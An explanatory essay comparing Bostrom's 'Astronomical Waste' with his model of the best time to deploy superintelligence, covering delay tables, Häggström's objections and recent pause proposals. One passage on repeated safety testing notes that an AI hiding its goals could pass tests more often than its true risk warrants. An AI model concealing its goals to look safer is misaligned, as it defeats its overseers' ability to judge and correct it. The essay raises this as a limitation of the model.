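In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculates what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. Most starlight now goes unused, and an advanced civilization could use that energy to support people living good lives. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars, and that computers powered by one star could do 10^42 operations per second. If simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations per second, the supercluster could support 10^38 minds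 at once.

Each century of delay therefore loses about 10^38 possible lives, or 10^29 every second. A more cautious estimate, which leaves out simulated minds and assumes ten billion biological people around each star, is still more than ten trillion possible lives per second.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. A delay loses only a small part of the future, while nearly all of it is threatened by an *existential risk*, his term for a disaster that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects.

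Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point saves, on average, 1% of the future. Bostrom therefore estimates that such a reduction is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The argument depends on counting possible future lives as much as present ones. Bostrom says it can allow for some discounting of the future, but even a rate that economists would consider low greatly shortens the delay it would justify. At a constant 1% a year, a one-year delay loses about 1% of the future's value, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about one year.

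### What the colder universe adds

Sandberg and colleagues say that the gain from waiting strengthens the argument in *Astronomical Waste*, because humanity has much more to lose.

A larger future raises the stakes, but it does not by itself make a longer delay worthwhile. If the future becomes 10^30 times as valuable, the 1% lost through delay and the 1% saved through safety both grow by that factor, so the balance between them stays the same.

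The plan to wait does make delay less harmful for another reason. Bostrom counts the energy of unused stars as a loss, but an agent saving matter for a trillion years would lose little by leaving their light unused. It would lose more from galaxies moving out of reach, which takes away about one part in five billion of its reachable resources each year. By that measure, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of about 50 million years, five times Bostrom's figure. If Bennett and colleagues are right, however, an unused star does waste negentropy that someone could have used at once, and Bostrom's figure is the better guide.

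Either way, the conclusion that safety matters more than speed holds. The factor of 10^30 could matter to someone comparing the far future with something that cooling doesn't multiply, such as harm to people alive today. But it is unlikely to persuade anyone who isn't already persuaded by 10^38 lives a century, which is about 10^28 times the world's population.

### Counting only people alive today

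In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) looks at the same decision from the point of view of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and aging that kill most of them. Bostrom compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In the simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Let x be the chance of failure. Deploying it immediately gives people more expected years than never deploying it if

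(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true when x is below about 97%. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares deploying now with never deploying, so it doesn't show that deploying now is best. People could wait while researchers made the AI safer. Bostrom's next model assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die at today's rate. The best time to deploy is when the risk has fallen to

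(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (about 0.07%) and r is the rate at which the risk falls.

If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. At that point, the gain and the loss from waiting another year are equal. Another year of safety work would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and roughly four-fifths of them would have survived if the AI had been deployed at the start.

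The table gives the best delay in different cases, calculated from Bostrom's formulas. The first figure in each cell is without discounting, and the second is with a 3% annual discount rate.

| How much the risk falls each year | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None / none | None / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
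| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years / 1.3 years | 1.7 years / 1.7 years | 1.9 years / 1.9 years |

If safety improves very quickly, people don't have to wait long. If it hardly improves, they gain little by waiting and many of them die in the meantime. The longest delays make sense when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly, but still fast enough to be worth waiting for.

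Discounting makes the best delay longer in this model. Most of the benefit of success comes centuries from now, so a 3% discount rate greatly reduces its value. Failure would take away the next few decades, which are discounted less. With this rate, the highest chance of failure at which deploying now is better than never deploying falls from 97% to about 44%.

The delay becomes shorter again if superintelligence also makes life better. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, and a 3% discount rate, the best delay is 11.3 years. It falls to 6.7 years if life after superintelligence is twice as good, and to 4.1 years if life is ten times as good. Further improvements make little difference because people still have to survive to enjoy them.

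Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built the system, because researchers can then study the system itself. In a model that includes this effect, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years between building a superintelligence and fully deploying it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Building the system sooner can even be worthwhile, because the period of fast safety work then starts earlier.

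In another version, researchers test the finished system repeatedly, deploying it sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The model assumes that the chance of failing a test equals the true risk of catastrophe at that time. An AI that was hiding its goals could fail less often than this assumption implies, and so look safer than it was.

The best delay could also be longer if doctors found a way to slow aging without superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years might justify a delay of 50 years. Older and sicker people have more reason to want early deployment than young and healthy people.

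Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might push research into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so AI would advance more suddenly once the pause ended. For these reasons, Bostrom says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Häggström's criticism

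Häggström objects that Bostrom sometimes finds it best to deploy superintelligence immediately even when the risk of killing everyone is 95%. This can happen in the basic model if safety work makes almost no progress. People then have little to gain by waiting, and a 5% chance of living 1,400 years gives them more expected years than a certainty of living 40.

The main criticism is that the calculation leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the wider analysis for later work. Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for which questions they answer first, especially if policymakers might act on the answer before anyone does the rest of the work.

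Häggström also argues that people want more than additional years of good life, and that many care about what happens after they die. Bostrom thinks people's concern for their families may roughly cancel out, because an older person might accept a delay for the sake of a grandchild, while a younger person might want to avoid one for the sake of a parent. Concern for people who have not been born yet doesn't cancel out in this way, because they are in no danger of dying during the delay. So even a model of what existing people want should probably give some weight to future generations.

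The third objection is about consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Bostrom's models calculate which choice would give people more good years, but do not address whether anyone has the right to make that choice for them. Häggström expects most people to find it absurd to trade a risk of extinction for a 1,000-year life. That is plausible, but he offers no survey to support it.

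### Why the two papers disagree

Bostrom's two papers give different advice mainly because the 2003 paper mostly considers the interests of everyone who could ever live, while the 2026 paper considers those of people alive today. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people should emphasize speed more, because many of them will die if the technology comes too late.

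The table uses the formula from the 2026 model to show how much this matters. It assumes that the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, with no discounting. The first row is Bostrom's model. The other two are original calculations for someone who counts all future lives equally, and they replace the yearly death rate with other losses from delay.

| What a year of delay costs | Yearly loss | Risk at deployment | Best delay |
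|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people alive today | 2.5% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| An assumed risk of extinction from other causes | One in 1,000 | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Galaxies that move out of reach | One in five billion | Two in a billion | 184 years |

Someone who counts all future lives would wait much longer, but far less than 10 million years. If the risk keeps falling by 10% a year, within two centuries it becomes so small that further delay isn't worth losing even a few galaxies. Safety work might stall before then. Other dangers, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, also continue during any delay, which makes the second row more realistic than the third.

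The cooling of the universe makes almost no difference to people alive today. Even if they live for 1,400 years, the background radiation will cool by only about one part in ten million in that time.

### How long the delays now under discussion are

The delays that AI developers are now considering are much shorter. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, which has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, and that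 the 60-to-90-day rule would put off the full automation of AI research by about two months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and it has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, 2026, *First look*). A 90-day delay would put less than one galaxy out of reach, but about 15 million people would die during it at today's rate. Even so, Bostrom's model of people alive today can favor a much longer delay. If a superintelligence was ready to deploy with a 20% risk of killing everyone, and safety work could halve that risk each year, the best delay would be more than two and a half years.
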